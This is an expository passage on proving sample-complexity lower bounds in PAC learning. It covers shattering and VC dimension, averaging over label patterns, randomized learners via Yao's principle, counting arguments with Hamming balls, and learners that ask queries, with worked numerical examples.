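# Proving that a learner must fail: averaging over label assignments on a shattered set

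## What has to be proved, and the terms needed

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of how many labelled examples a method needs before its predictions on new cases become reliable. Some of its theorems guarantee that a certain method will do well. Others are lower bounds, which show that every method needs at least a certain number of examples. A standard way to prove a lower bound is to take a set of points that can carry every possible combination of labels, treat each combination as a separate learning problem, and average the learner's mistakes over all of them. The labels the learner has seen carry no information about the rest, so the average is high, and the learner must do at least that badly on at least one of the problems.

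Such a proof needs an exact statement of what successful learning would be, because what it establishes is the denial of that statement.

### Points, labels and error

*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) uses the example of a man of "medium build", defined as weighing between 150 and 185 pounds and being between 5'4" and 6'0" tall. A learner who does not know these limits gets the height and weight of each of several randomly chosen men, and whether he has a medium build. The learner must find a rule that classifies other men nearly as the true concept would.

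The domain X is the set of all possible points, which here are pairs of height and weight. A label is 0 or 1. A labelling function f gives every point its true label, and a probability distribution D over X determines how often each point turns up. Training starts with m independent draws from D. The ordered list of these points without labels is the sample vector, and the same list with the labels given by f is the sample. A learner is any rule, possibly randomized, that uses a sample to produce a prediction for every point of X, including points not in the sample. Its error is the probability that its prediction is wrong on a new point drawn from D.

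The learner is given neither D nor f, but its examples are drawn from the same D that is used to measure its error. A region of X where D puts little probability yields few examples, but mistakes there also add little to the error. Without this link, no guarantee could hold for all distributions.

### The guarantee and its denial

No learner can guarantee zero error with certainty. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives two reasons. There is always some chance of a useless sample, such as a single point drawn over and over. Even a representative sample is finite, so it will miss some fine detail of D. The guarantee therefore has two tolerances. The accuracy ε is the largest error allowed, and the confidence δ is the largest allowed probability of exceeding it. A learner that meets both is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), where "probably" refers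 to δ and "approximately" to ε.

The guarantee is relative to a hypothesis class H, the set of labelling functions from which the true one is assumed to come. In the example H is the set of all rectangles with sides parallel to the axes. H is PAC learnable if the following holds:

> There are a learner A and a function m₀(ε, δ) such that, for all ε and δ between 0 and 1, every distribution D on X, every f in H, and every sample size m ≥ m₀(ε, δ), the error of A is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

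For rectangles, a simple learner predicts "medium build" inside the smallest rectangle that contains all the positive examples and "no" everywhere else. Blumer and colleagues show that (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples are enough for this learner, which is 176 men when ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The formula does not contain D, so 176 is enough for jockeys or for basketball players, provided that the rule is tested on men from the same population as the sample. The sample complexity of the class is the smallest number of examples that lets some learner meet ε and δ on every distribution considered.

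The order of the quantifiers is essential. The learner and the sample size come first, and then an opponent who knows both picks D and f. In the reverse order the statement would be nearly empty, because for any single D and f, the learner that always outputs f makes no mistakes and needs no examples. A lower bound therefore shows that no single learner can handle all the problems on the opponent's list, not that any particular problem is unlearnable.

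Negating the guarantee turns every "there is" into "for every" and the other way round. Strictly, the result is that for every learner and every proposed function m₀ there are some ε and δ, some D and f, and some sample size of at least m₀(ε, δ) at which the learner fails. Proofs of unlearnability usually deliver more than this:

> There are fixed ε and δ such that, for every learner A and every sample size m, some distribution D and function f in H make the error of A exceed ε with probability greater than δ.

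Here the same constants ε and δ work for every learner and every sample size m, so more data does not guarantee success. In the version that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove, any ε below 1/8 and any δ below 1/7 will do. The distribution on which the learner fails may differ for each m, as Antos and Lugosi (1998) stress in *Strong Minimax Lower Bounds for Learning*, so the result leaves open how fast the error falls on one fixed distribution. For a learnable class, a statement of the same form can still hold for every m below some threshold, which is then a lower bound on the sample complexity.

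Statisticians write the same thing with suprema. In *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning* (Devroye and Lugosi, 1995), Lₙ is the learner's error after n examples and L is the smallest error that any function in the class achieves. The guarantee is that the supremum of P{Lₙ − L ≥ ε}, over all distributions with L = 0, is at most δ once n reaches a threshold N(ε, δ). Proving a lower bound means showing that this supremum stays above δ for every learner. Devroye and Lugosi note that their bounds also hold for randomized learners. Some theorems bound the expected value of Lₙ instead. Antos and Lugosi call bounding the probabilities harder and more interesting, since those probabilities describe the whole distribution of the error.

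The guarantee goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), where it was stricter in some respects. A single parameter h set both tolerances, so the error had to be at most 1/h with probability at least 1 − 1/h. The learner also had to finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time could grow no faster than a fixed power of h and of the size of the problem. Under a time limit, a class can be unlearnable merely because the computation takes too long. Valiant's evidence for unlearnable classes was of this sort. If secure ciphers exist, then some functions are easy to compute, but no feasible procedure can learn them from examples. Blumer and colleagues first dropped the time limit and did not even require that a computer could carry out the learner's rule. Lower bounds for learners in this wide sense concern only information, so they hold however fast the machine is.

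### Shattering and the VC dimension

Whether the guarantee can hold depends on how rich H is, measured by counting the label patterns its functions can produce. A label pattern on a finite set of d points assigns a label to every point, and there are 2^d such patterns. H shatters the set if its functions produce all 2^d patterns. The VC dimension of H (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set H shatters, or infinite if H shatters sets of every finite size.

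Intervals on the real line make a good first case. Each function in this class labels the points inside some interval 1 and all other points 0. For the two points 1 and 2 there are four patterns to check:

- The interval from 0.5 to 2.5 gives both points the label 1.
- The interval from 0.5 to 1.5 gives 1 to the first point only.
- The interval from 1.5 to 2.5 gives 1 to the second point only.
- The interval from 5 to 6 gives both the label 0.

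So intervals shatter this set. For any three points a < b < c, no interval produces the pattern 1, 0, 1, because an interval that contains a and c also contains b. The other seven patterns are possible, but shattering requires all eight, so intervals shatter no set of three points and their VC dimension is 2.

Proving that the VC dimension is at least d requires finding only one shattered set of d points, while proving that it is at most d requires showing that no set of d + 1 points is shattered. A lower bound on sample size needs only the first, easier proof, because the opponent chooses where to put the points.

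Similar reasoning gives the VC dimension of other classes. Thresholds, which label everything to the left of some number 1 and the rest 0, have VC dimension 1, because they can never give 0 to the smaller of two points and 1 to the larger. Unions of up to s intervals have VC dimension 2s. The rectangles in the medium-build example have VC dimension 4. Given any five points in the plane, a rectangle that contains a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest point also contains any point left over, so it cannot label that point 0 and the others 1. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary (a line in the plane, a plane in ordinary space), and half-spaces in n dimensions have VC dimension n + 1. The class of all finite unions of intervals has infinite VC dimension, because we can produce any pattern on any finite set by putting a tiny interval around each point that should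 get a 1.

The VC dimension does not count the functions in a class or its adjustable parameters. The class of thresholds is infinite but has VC dimension 1. A finite class H has VC dimension at most log₂|H|, because it takes 2^d different functions to shatter d points, but the true value may be far lower. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a class that has infinite VC dimension but only one parameter, θ. Its functions label x with 1 when sin(θx) is positive and 0 otherwise.

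The growth function of a class is the largest number of patterns the class can produce on r points. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) proved in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* that it either equals 2^r for every r or is at most r^n + 1 for some fixed n. Intervals, which have VC dimension 2, produce 7 of the 8 patterns on three points, but only 56 of the 1,024 on ten points.

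This split reappears in learning. Blumer and colleagues prove that, under a mild technical condition, a class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. They also show that, for fixed ε and δ, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the VC dimension. The "if" half is a guarantee for learners that output a member of the class consistent with the sample. The "only if" half is a lower bound, which they prove by averaging over label patterns.

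Vapnik and Chervonenkis had a draft of their results on uniform convergence in July 1966 and published the proofs in 1971. Antos and Lugosi also credit them with an early lower bound on the expected error, citing a 1979 work. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth brought the VC dimension into Valiant's model in 1989. Their paper and another from the same year by Ehrenfeucht and colleagues gave the first lower bounds on the probability of a large error.

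### What the learner must match, and what it may output

So far we have assumed that some function in H labels every point correctly. This is called the realizable setting, and it is often unrealistic. For example, a judge might label the builds of two men of the same height and weight differently, and then no function of height and weight can match both labels.

In the agnostic setting the labels are arbitrary. D becomes a distribution over pairs of a point and a label, and its marginal is the distribution of the points alone. Since a small error may be impossible for any learner, the guarantee requires only that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's error is at most ε above that of the best function in H. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David credit this formulation to Haussler (1992). In a realizable problem the best function in H has error zero, so the agnostic guarantee reduces to the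 earlier one. Any learner that succeeds in the agnostic setting therefore succeeds in the realizable setting, and a proof of failure in the realizable setting covers both. A proof of failure in the agnostic setting need not cover the realizable one. If it relies on noisy labels, it may give a larger bound, but that bound does not apply to problems with clean labels.

A proper learner must return a member of H, as Valiant required, while an improper learner may return any function. In the interval problem, an improper learner could return a union of forty intervals, or a table that lists a separate label for each point. For some classes, this freedom can make the computation easier. If a lower bound applied only to proper learners, an improper learner might still succeed with fewer examples. The lower bound of Blumer and colleagues holds for learners with any hypothesis space, because it depends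 only on which labels the learner predicts at the points of the shattered set.

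## The basic proof: averaging over all labelings

Only the learner's predictions on the shattered set matter, so the proof can use just a finite set of points. There are then finitely many labelling functions and finitely many possible samples, so the proof needs only counting and averaging.

Suppose that H shatters the points x₁, …, x_d, and that a deterministic learner gets m < d examples (randomized learners come later). We claim that for at least one labeling of these points, the learner's error, averaged over samples, is at least (d − m)/(2d).

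### The steps

1. Let D give each of the d points probability 1/d. The learner's error is then the number of these points that it labels wrongly, divided by d.
2. For each of the 2^d label patterns, pick a function in H that produces it. Shattering guarantees that there is one. This makes 2^d learning problems, all realizable and all with the same D.
3. List the possible sample vectors. There are d^m of them, and they are equally likely in every one of the problems, because D does not depend on the labels.
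4. Fix one sample vector and one point v that does not appear in it. Sort the patterns into pairs that differ at v and agree everywhere else. Both patterns in a pair give the same labels to the points in the sample vector, so the learner receives the same sample and makes the same prediction at v. One pattern labels v 0 and the other labels it 1, so the prediction is wrong for exactly one of the two. Over all 2^d patterns, the learner is therefore wrong at v exactly half the time.
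5. Keep the sample vector fixed and add up over the unseen points. There are at least d − m of these, since m draws produce at most m different points. Each adds 1/d × 1/2 to the error averaged over patterns, which is therefore at least (d − m)/(2d). Mistakes on points in the sample could only raise it.
6. Step 5 holds for every sample vector, so the average over all patterns and all sample vectors is also at least (d − m)/(2d).
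7. This overall average is the mean of 2^d numbers, one for each pattern, namely the learner's average error on that pattern. At least one of the numbers must be as large as their mean.

Step 4 assumes only that the learner produces the same output whenever it gets the same input. The step therefore holds even if the learner is given H, the d points and the fact that D is uniform on them, as long as it isn't given the pattern of labels.

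Blumer and colleagues count in blocks instead of pairs. If a sample vector contains l different points, there are 2^l ways to label them, and each way is compatible with 2^(d−l) patterns. The learner outputs one rule for the whole block of compatible patterns, and at any unseen point that rule is right for exactly half of the block. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, an online blueprint of proofs in learning theory, uses a probabilistic form of the proof, in which a fair coin toss decides the label of each point. Given the sample and its labels, the labels of the unseen points are still independent fair coin tosses, so any prediction there is wrong with probability 1/2. This gives the same average number of mistakes, and independence also determines how the number varies around that average.

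### Why the average over patterns comes first

The learner's errors can be arranged in a table with a row for each pattern and a column for each sample vector. Each entry is the learner's error when that pattern labels that sample vector. The proof shows that some row has a high average error, but the pairing argument applies to columns.

It is impossible to prove a bound for every row, because the learner may happen to favour the right pattern. *Understanding Machine Learning (II)*, an online commentary on the textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, points out that a learner might ignore its sample altogether and still guess every label correctly. A learner that always answers 0, for example, has a row full of zeros for the all-zeros pattern. Within a column such luck cancels out, because a correct guess at an unseen point for one pattern is a mistake for its partner. The proof therefore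 averages down each column, combines the columns, and only then reads the total by rows. If err(b, s) is the error for pattern b and sample vector s, the chain is:

> max over b of (average over s of err(b, s)) ≥ average over b and s of err(b, s) ≥ min over s of (average over b of err(b, s)) ≥ (d − m)/(2d).

The middle quantity is the same whether we average over b or over s first, because the sum of a finite table does not depend on the order of addition. *No Free Lunch & Sauer's Lemma* (Livni, 2017) cites Fubini's theorem for this step, the general result on exchanging two averages, which matters when the table is infinite.

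The proof shows that a bad labelling exists without identifying it, because the proof must work for any learner and different learners fail on different labellings. *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch* (Sutherland, 2025) gives this as the reason for starting with a random labelling and choosing a particular one later. This is called the probabilistic method, often attributed to Paul Erdős, which proves that an object with some property exists by showing that a random object has the property on average. The random choice is only a device in the proof, and the conclusion does not assume that real labels are random or that all labellings are equally likely.

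### Four points and two examples

With d = 4 and m = 2 we can work out the whole table. The rectangles in the medium-build example have VC dimension 4, so this case applies to them. There are 2⁴ = 16 patterns and 4² = 16 sample vectors, which makes 256 entries.

Each pattern is a string of four labels, one for each point. For the sample vector (x₁, x₂) and the unseen point x₃, the patterns 0100 and 0110 form a pair because they differ only at x₃. In both cases the learner sees x₁ with label 0 and x₂ with label 1, so it gives the same answer at x₃, which is right for one pattern and wrong for the other. The 16 patterns make eight such pairs, so the learner is wrong at x₃ for exactly eight patterns. The same is true at x₄. If the learner makes no mistakes on x₁ and x₂, the average of this column is 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/4.

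Twelve of the sample vectors contain two different points, and their columns all average 1/4. The other four contain the same point twice, which leaves three points unseen and gives a column average of 3/8. The average of the whole table is (12 × 1/4 + 4 × 3/8)/16, or about 0.281. The general bound gives (4 − 2)/(2 × 4) = 0.25, which is slightly lower because it doesn't account for samples that contain the same point twice.

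The unseen mass is the total probability of the points that did not appear in the sample. Each point is missing from the sample with probability (1 − 1/d)^m, so the average unseen mass is also (1 − 1/d)^m. A learner that makes no mistakes on points it has seen is wrong, on average, on half of the unseen mass, so its average error is exactly (1/2)(1 − 1/d)^m. Here, with d = 4 and m = 2, that is (1/2)(3/4)² ≈ 0.281.

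Every learner that memorizes its sample therefore has the same overall average, whatever it predicts elsewhere. These learners differ only in how their mistakes are spread over the patterns. The table below compares three such learners. At unseen points, one always answers 0, one gives the more common label in its sample (0 if there is a tie), and one tosses a fair coin.

| Number of 1s in the pattern | Number of patterns | Average error, answering 0 | Average error, following the majority | Average error, tossing a coin |
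|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.281 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.141 | 0.188 | 0.281 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.281 | 0.375 | 0.281 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.422 | 0.375 | 0.281 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5625 | 0 | 0.281 |
| All patterns | 16 | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.281 |

The learner that answers 0 at every unseen point makes no errors on the all-zeros pattern. On the all-ones pattern it is wrong at all of those points, so its average error equals the average unseen mass, (3/4)² = 0.5625. Following the majority works perfectly when all four labels are the same, but its errors on the mixed patterns offset this advantage in the average over all patterns. If we knew that constant patterns were common in practice, we would have good reason to prefer the majority rule. The proof gives no such reason, because it concerns a guarantee for all patterns.

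### Why randomizing does not help

The coin-tossing learner has a lower worst case than the other two, but no use of randomness can get below the bound. A randomized learner can make all its coin tosses in advance and write them down as a list r. Once r is fixed, the learner is deterministic, so steps 1 to 6 apply and its table has an average of at least (d − m)/(2d). This is true for every r, so it is also true after averaging over r. We pick the pattern with the highest average only after this step.

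Here too, we average over r before picking a pattern, which gives us one pattern that is bad for the learner on average over its coin tosses. If we picked a bad pattern separately for each r, the patterns might differ, and we might have no single problem on which the randomized learner does badly. The pattern may depend on the learner's program, but not on the outcome of its tosses.

This is a case of Yao's principle, which Andrew Yao put forward in 1977 for randomized algorithms. For any probability distribution over problems, there is a lowest average loss that a deterministic algorithm can achieve, and every randomized algorithm has an expected loss at least that high on at least one problem. To prove a lower bound for all randomized algorithms, it is therefore enough to find one distribution that is hard for deterministic ones. In our proof, the loss is the error, and the hard distribution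 gives every label pattern the same probability.

The principle is stronger when there are finitely many problems and finitely many deterministic algorithms. In that case, the lowest expected error a deterministic algorithm can achieve under the hardest distribution over problems equals the expected error of the best randomized algorithm on its worst problem. In the example with four points, this common value is 0.281. No learner can have a lower average error over the patterns, and the coin-tossing learner has exactly this average error on every pattern. So as long as D is uniform on the four points, no proof can show that every learner has a worst-case average error above 0.281. An opponent who may also change D can sometimes force a higher error.

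### From average error to probability of failure

The PAC guarantee limits how often the error may exceed ε, so a lower bound on the average error does not contradict it directly. But because the error is never more than 1, a high average means that samples with large error cannot be too rare.

Let p be the probability that the error exceeds some threshold a. The error is at most 1 in those cases and at most a in all others, so its average is at most p + a(1 − p). Rearranging gives:

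> p ≥ (average error − a)/(1 − a).

If the shattered set has twice as many points as there are examples (d = 2m), the average error on the bad pattern is at least 1/4. Setting a = 1/8 gives p ≥ (1/8)/(7/8) = 1/7, so the error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Sutherland calls this step "reverse Markov". Markov's inequality limits how often a nonnegative quantity can be large. Applying it to 1 minus the error limits how often the error can be small.

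The choice of 1/8 is arbitrary. A threshold of 1/5 gives a failure probability of at least 1/16, and a threshold of 1/20 gives at least about 0.21. Authors often round these constants down. Livni, for example, states the theorem with an error of at least 1/10 and a probability of at least 1/10, although the same calculation gives a probability of at least 1/6. Any positive constants are enough to show that a class is unlearnable.

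The step gives a loose bound because it uses only the average error and the fact that the error lies between 0 and 1. It therefore allows for a learner whose error is 1/8 with probability 6/7 and 1 with probability 1/7, although a learner that memorizes its sample never has an error of 1. In the four-point example, an error above 1/8 means at least one mistake. The coin-tossing learner avoids this only by guessing every unseen label correctly, which happens with probability (3/4)(1/4) + (1/4)(1/8), or about 0.22. It therefore fails about 78% of the time, while the general argument shows only that it fails at least 14% of the time. Counting successes directly instead of using the average gives a sharper result.

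A computer has checked all of this theorem, including the step to 1/7. Hirata's *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (2025) follows the textbook proof of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David and is written for Isabelle/HOL, a program that accepts a proof only if every line follows from what came before. The proof takes two pages in the book and 435 lines in Isabelle/HOL, according to Hirata's slides, *No-Free-Lunch Theorem for ML in Isabelle/HOL* (2025).

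The pairing argument is a separate lemma in Hirata's proof file, *Theory No_Free_Lunch_ML*. If a finite set splits into pairs and a function's values add up to k in each pair, then the sum over the whole set is k times half the number of elements. Hirata proves this by removing one pair at a time. Here, the function is 1 for each pattern on which the learner is wrong at v and 0 for the others, so k = 1.

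The formal version also states some conditions that the textbook omits, mainly that the learner's prediction must be a measurable function of the sample and the new point, so that the probability of a wrong prediction is well defined. Hirata's learner is deterministic, so extending the result to randomized learners needs the extra argument about fixing the coin tosses. The theorem is about arbitrary labelling functions on a large enough domain. Applying the same argument to a set that a class H shatters gives the version for H.

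### How many examples a learner needs

Blumer and colleagues turn the argument around to get a bound on the sample size. Suppose a learner does meet ε and δ. On every pattern its error is at most ε, except with probability at most δ, when it can be as high as 1. Its average error is therefore at most ε(1 − δ) + δ. On some pattern, however, the average is at least (d − m)/(2d). Both statements can be true only if

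> m ≥ d(1 − 2(ε(1 − δ) + δ)).

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.71d. Half-spaces in 1,000 dimensions have VC dimension 1,001, so any learner for them needs at least 711 examples. Using the exact average unseen mass in place of (d − m)/d raises the minimum to 1,239.

The formula gives a much weaker bound when d is small. For the rectangles, d = 4, so the formula shows only that a learner needs at least three men in its sample, while the best guarantee quoted earlier for the smallest-rectangle learner requires 176. One reason for the gap is that the bound never exceeds d, however small ε and δ are, because under the uniform distribution every point of the shattered set is likely to be drawn. Putting most of the probability on one point gives a bound that grows as ε shrinks. The formula also gives no information when ε(1 − δ) + δ is at least 1/2, which is always the case when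 δ is at least 1/2.

Learnability depends on the growth with d. If H has infinite VC dimension, then for every m it shatters some set of 2m points, and the proof applies to that set. So for every sample size and every learner, there is a problem in the class on which the learner has an error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. H is therefore not PAC learnable. For example, if H is the class of finite unions of intervals, the opponent can use the whole numbers from 1 to 2,000 against a learner with 1,000 examples, and those from 1 to two million against a learner with a million.

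Devroye and Lugosi credit Devroye with an earlier result of this kind for the class of all measurable functions. *Understanding Machine Learning* also starts with the class of all functions and calls the result the No-Free-Lunch theorem, a name also used for theorems by David Wolpert. The opponent needs only the functions that H realizes on the shattered set, so the book then extends the result to any class of infinite VC dimension.

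An exercise in the same book strengthens the conclusion. If the shattered set has km points instead of 2m, the average error on the bad pattern is at least 1/2 − 1/(2k). That is 0.45 for k = 10 and 0.495 for k = 100, close to the 1/2 that a learner would get by tossing a coin for every label without looking at any data. A class of infinite VC dimension shatters sets of every size, so the opponent can make k as large as necessary. Such a class is therefore unlearnable even under mild demands, such as an error of at most 1/4 with probability at least 0.7. A learner that met this demand on every problem would have an average error of at most 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.475 on each, which a shattered set of 21m points rules out.

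## Counting the pairs on which the learner succeeds

The four-point example showed that passing from average error to probability of failure weakens the bound considerably. Counting the learner's successes directly avoids most of this loss.

As before, D is uniform on a shattered set of d points and the learner gets m < d examples. A successful pair is a label pattern and a sample vector for which the learner's error is at most ε. Every point has probability 1/d, so the learner succeeds when it mislabels at most εd of them. The table still has a row for each pattern and a column for each sample vector, but each entry now records success or failure. The share of successes in a row is the probability that the learner succeeds on that pattern.

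### How many patterns one output can serve

The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of points on which they differ. The Hamming ball of radius r around a pattern contains every pattern within distance r of it. The learner's output on the shattered set is a pattern, and the learner succeeds exactly when the true pattern lies in the ball of radius εd around that output.

For a fixed sample vector with l different points, there are 2^l possible samples. As in the block count of Blumer and colleagues, a deterministic learner gives one output for each sample, and each sample is compatible with 2^(d−l) patterns.

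If the output agrees with the labels in the sample, it is within ε of the compatible patterns that differ from it on at most εd of the d − l unseen points. The fraction of compatible patterns that meet this condition equals the probability of getting at most εd heads in d − l fair coin tosses, where each head represents a mistake. An output that contradicts the sample does no better, because it also gets at least one sample point wrong for every compatible pattern.

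The same limit applies to each of the 2^l samples, so it applies to the whole column. It is loosest when l is as large as possible, since fewer coins make it easier to stay under εd heads, and l is never more than m. All columns are equally likely, so for the table as a whole:

> share of successful pairs ≤ P(d − m fair coins show at most εd heads).

The average over the rows is the same number, so in at least one row the learner succeeds no more often than this average. For a randomized learner, we fix the coin tosses, apply the bound, and then average over the tosses, as in the averaging proof.

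### Twenty points and ten examples

Let d = 20, m = 10 and ε = 0.1, so that the learner succeeds if it gets at most two of the 20 labels wrong. If the ten draws are all different, their points can be labeled in 1,024 ways, and each of the resulting samples is compatible with 1,024 patterns on the full set. An output that fits its sample succeeds on the one compatible pattern that equals it, the 10 that differ from it at one unseen point, and the 45 that differ at two, for a total of 56 out of 1,024, or 5.5%.

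Sample vectors with repeated points leave more labels to guess, so the learner succeeds on at most 5.5% of all pairs. It therefore fails with probability at least 94.5% on some pattern. The averaging proof gives a much weaker bound for the same problem. Its average error is at least (20 − 10)/40 = 0.25, so the reverse Markov step gives a failure probability of at least (0.25 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 16.7%.

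The averaging proof uses only the mean number of mistakes, which is five in ten guesses. The counting argument also uses the fact that ten fair coin flips rarely give two or fewer heads.

The bound of 5.5% is calculated as if every sample vector had ten different points, but most do not. For each number of different points, the table below shows how often it occurs and the largest share of patterns on which a learner can succeed.

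| Different points in the sample | Probability | Largest share of successful patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 3.3% |
| 8 | 37.2% | 1.9% |
| 7 | 22.4% | 1.1% |
| 6 | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| 5 or fewer | 0.8% | less than 0.4% |

Weighting the last column by the middle one gives 2.2%. This figure cannot be improved for the uniform distribution, because every learner that memorizes its sample reaches it on average, and a learner that tosses a coin at each unseen point reaches it on every pattern.

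### Most patterns defeat the learner

So far we have found one bad pattern, but the count also limits the number of good ones. A pattern is good if the learner succeeds on it at least half the time. If a share g of the patterns is good, they contribute at least g/2 to the average success rate, which is at most 5.5%. So g is at most 11%, and the learner fails more than half the time on at least 89% of patterns. This is Markov's inequality applied to the success rate. With the exact average of 2.2%, the limit on g drops to 4.5%.

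Actual learners can fall well short of even that. A learner that memorizes its sample and answers 0 at every other point succeeds whenever the sample misses at most two of the points labelled 1. This happens 53% of the time on patterns with four 1s, but only 30% of the time on patterns with five. Its good patterns are therefore those with at most four 1s, which make up 6,196 of the 1,048,576 patterns, or 0.6%.

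Which patterns are good depends on the learner, and for a learner that answers 1 at unseen points, a different 0.6% of the patterns are good. The claim about "most patterns" counts every pattern equally, so it gives the probability of failure on a real problem only if there is reason to think that all patterns are equally likely there.

The difference between the two proofs widens as the numbers grow. With 100 points, 50 examples and the same ε, a success requires at most 10 heads in 50 tosses, which has a probability of about 12 in a million. The averaging proof still gives a failure probability of 16.7%, because its bound depends only on the ratio of m to d. A standard inequality describes the trend. For any a below 1/2, the probability that n fair coins show at most an heads is at most e^(−2n(1/2 − a)²). If d = 2m and ε is below 1/4, the share of successful pairs is therefore at most

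> e^(−2m(1/2 − 2ε)²),

which shrinks exponentially as m grows.

This also strengthens the conclusion about classes of infinite VC dimension. Suppose a learner has ten examples and the opponent uses 1,000 shattered points. The learner must guess the labels of at least 990 points, and each guess is wrong with probability 1/2. Its error is at most 0.4 only if it gets at most 400 of these labels wrong, which has a probability of less than one in ten million. The reverse Markov step, applied to the average error of 0.495, shows only that the learner fails with probability at least about 16%. Because the opponent can use as many shattered points as it likes, no learner for such a class can guarantee any error below 1/2 with any positive probability, however many examples it gets.

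For a class of finite VC dimension, the count gives a simple bound on the number of examples. Suppose a learner meets ε and δ with δ below 1/2. Then d − m coins must show at most εd heads more than half the time. That is possible only if εd is at least (d − m)/2, so

> m ≥ (1 − 2ε)d.

Unlike the formula from the averaging proof, the formula from the count does not contain the confidence δ. For ε = 0.1, the averaging formula gives no information once δ reaches 0.45, but the count still requires 0.8d examples at δ = 0.49. For half-spaces in 1,000 dimensions, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, counting raises the minimum number of examples from 711 to 801. Allowing for repeated points as well raises it to about 1,750, compared with 1,239 from the average unseen mass.

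### Learners that ask questions

The proof so far assumes that examples arrive at random, so it does not yet cover a learner that chooses its own questions. Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis (1990), in *Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries*, consider the extreme case, a learner that may ask any yes-or-no question about the unknown function. A question may concern one label or all of them at once (for example, "Is the number of 1s even?"), and it may depend on earlier answers.

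A cruder count works for this learner, which asks m yes-or-no questions instead of drawing a random sample. Once its coin tosses are fixed, its output depends only on the answers, so it has at most 2^m possible outputs. Each output is within ε of only the patterns in one Hamming ball. In the example with 20 points, a ball of radius 2 contains 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 patterns, so ten questions cover at most 2^10 × 211 of the 2^20 patterns, or 20.6%. The learner is certain to fail on the rest, at least 79.4% of the patterns, because nothing random remains that could change its output.

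The limit for random examples was 5.5%, and the two figures differ because the ball of 211 includes patterns that contradict the sample. If the learner has seen the labels of ten points, only 56 of the 211 patterns agree with its output at all ten. The other 155 would have produced a different sample and so a different output. The answers to arbitrary questions need not reveal any individual label, so patterns cannot be excluded from the ball in this way.

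A learner can in fact reach the limit of 20.6%. It needs 1,024 patterns whose balls of radius 2 do not overlap, so any two of them must differ on at least five points. Error-correcting codes supply such lists. For example, the Golay code can be cut down to 1,024 patterns on 20 points, any two of which differ on at least six. The learner numbers these patterns and uses its ten questions to ask for the binary digits of the number of the pattern whose ball contains the true one. It succeeds if the true pattern lies in one of the balls. Asking for the labels of ten points and guessing the rest would succeed on only 5.5% of patterns, so well-chosen questions raise the success rate almost fourfold.

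The same count gives a minimum number of questions, m. To succeed with probability at least 1 − δ on every pattern, the learner needs 2^m × 211 ≥ (1 − δ) × 2^20, so m must be at least 13 for δ = 0.05 and at least 12 for δ = 1/2. Tolerating failure half the time saves only one question because it roughly halves the requirement, and each question doubles the number of possible outputs.

Kulkarni and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for any class and any fixed distribution, including cases where balls differ in size. They choose N functions, any two of which disagree with probability at least 2ε, so no output can have error below ε for two of them. For each set of answers, the learner can therefore succeed on at most one function. Its success probabilities over the N functions sum to at most 2^m, while the guarantee requires each to exceed 1 − δ, so m must be at least log₂((1 − δ)N).

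Kulkarni (1989), in *On Metric Entropy, Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension, and Learnability for a Class of Distributions*, gives a lower bound on the length of the list on a shattered set by repeatedly choosing a pattern and discarding every pattern too close to it. With 20 points and ε = 0.1, each choice discards at most the 6,196 patterns in a ball of radius 4, so the list has at least 170 entries. By the coin-tossing inequality, the list's length grows exponentially with d when ε is below 1/4. The number of questions needed therefore grows at least in proportion to the VC dimension, and even a questioner who knows D cannot learn a class of infinite VC dimension. For the 20 points, this method shows only that eight questions are necessary, whereas counting the balls directly shows that 13 are. The advantage of Kulkarni's method is that it needs no formula for the size of a ball.

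Kulkarni also reports that Benedek and Itai had already proved the same logarithmic bound for learners that receive random examples from a known distribution. Once the points are fixed, each label gives the learner one yes-or-no answer.

Kulkarni and colleagues show that if D is unknown, a learner that asks yes-or-no questions, receives no random examples and must return a member of the class can learn only finite classes. Thresholds on the real line have VC dimension 1 and are easy to learn from random examples, but this learner cannot learn them. After any finite number of answers, infinitely many combinations of a threshold and a distribution remain possible, and the distribution may put all its weight on two points that the learner has had no reason to tell apart. Random examples show where the probability lies, but an adversary can answer any finite number of yes-or-no questions without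 revealing it.

A recent proof makes different use of the limit on how many functions one output can accurately fit. In *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning*, Larsen, Mathiasen and colleagues (2026) study learners that must usually return the same output when run twice on independent samples from the same problem, with the same internal coin tosses. They fix the tosses so that, for each of 99% of the functions in their class, the learner nearly always returns one particular accurate output. A small sample rarely distinguishes a function from its close neighbours, so neighbours tend to share an output. By analysing how the neighbourhoods connect, they show that very many functions would then share a single output. But two functions that share an accurate output can disagree with probability at most 2ε, and the class does not have that many functions so close together.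 They conclude that the number of examples must grow at least like (log|H|)^(3/2)/ε, up to smaller logarithmic factors. Without requiring repeatable outputs, the corresponding lower bound grows like log|H|/ε.

### Positive examples and membership queries

*What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) returns to Valiant's original 1984 model, which differs from PAC learning in three ways. The learner sees only positive examples, drawn from a distribution D on points where the true function is 1. It may also ask membership queries, in which it names a point and learns the label there. Its output may never label a point 1 if the true label is 0, although it may miss positive points of total probability up to ε. The learner must meet these requirements with probability at least 1 − δ.

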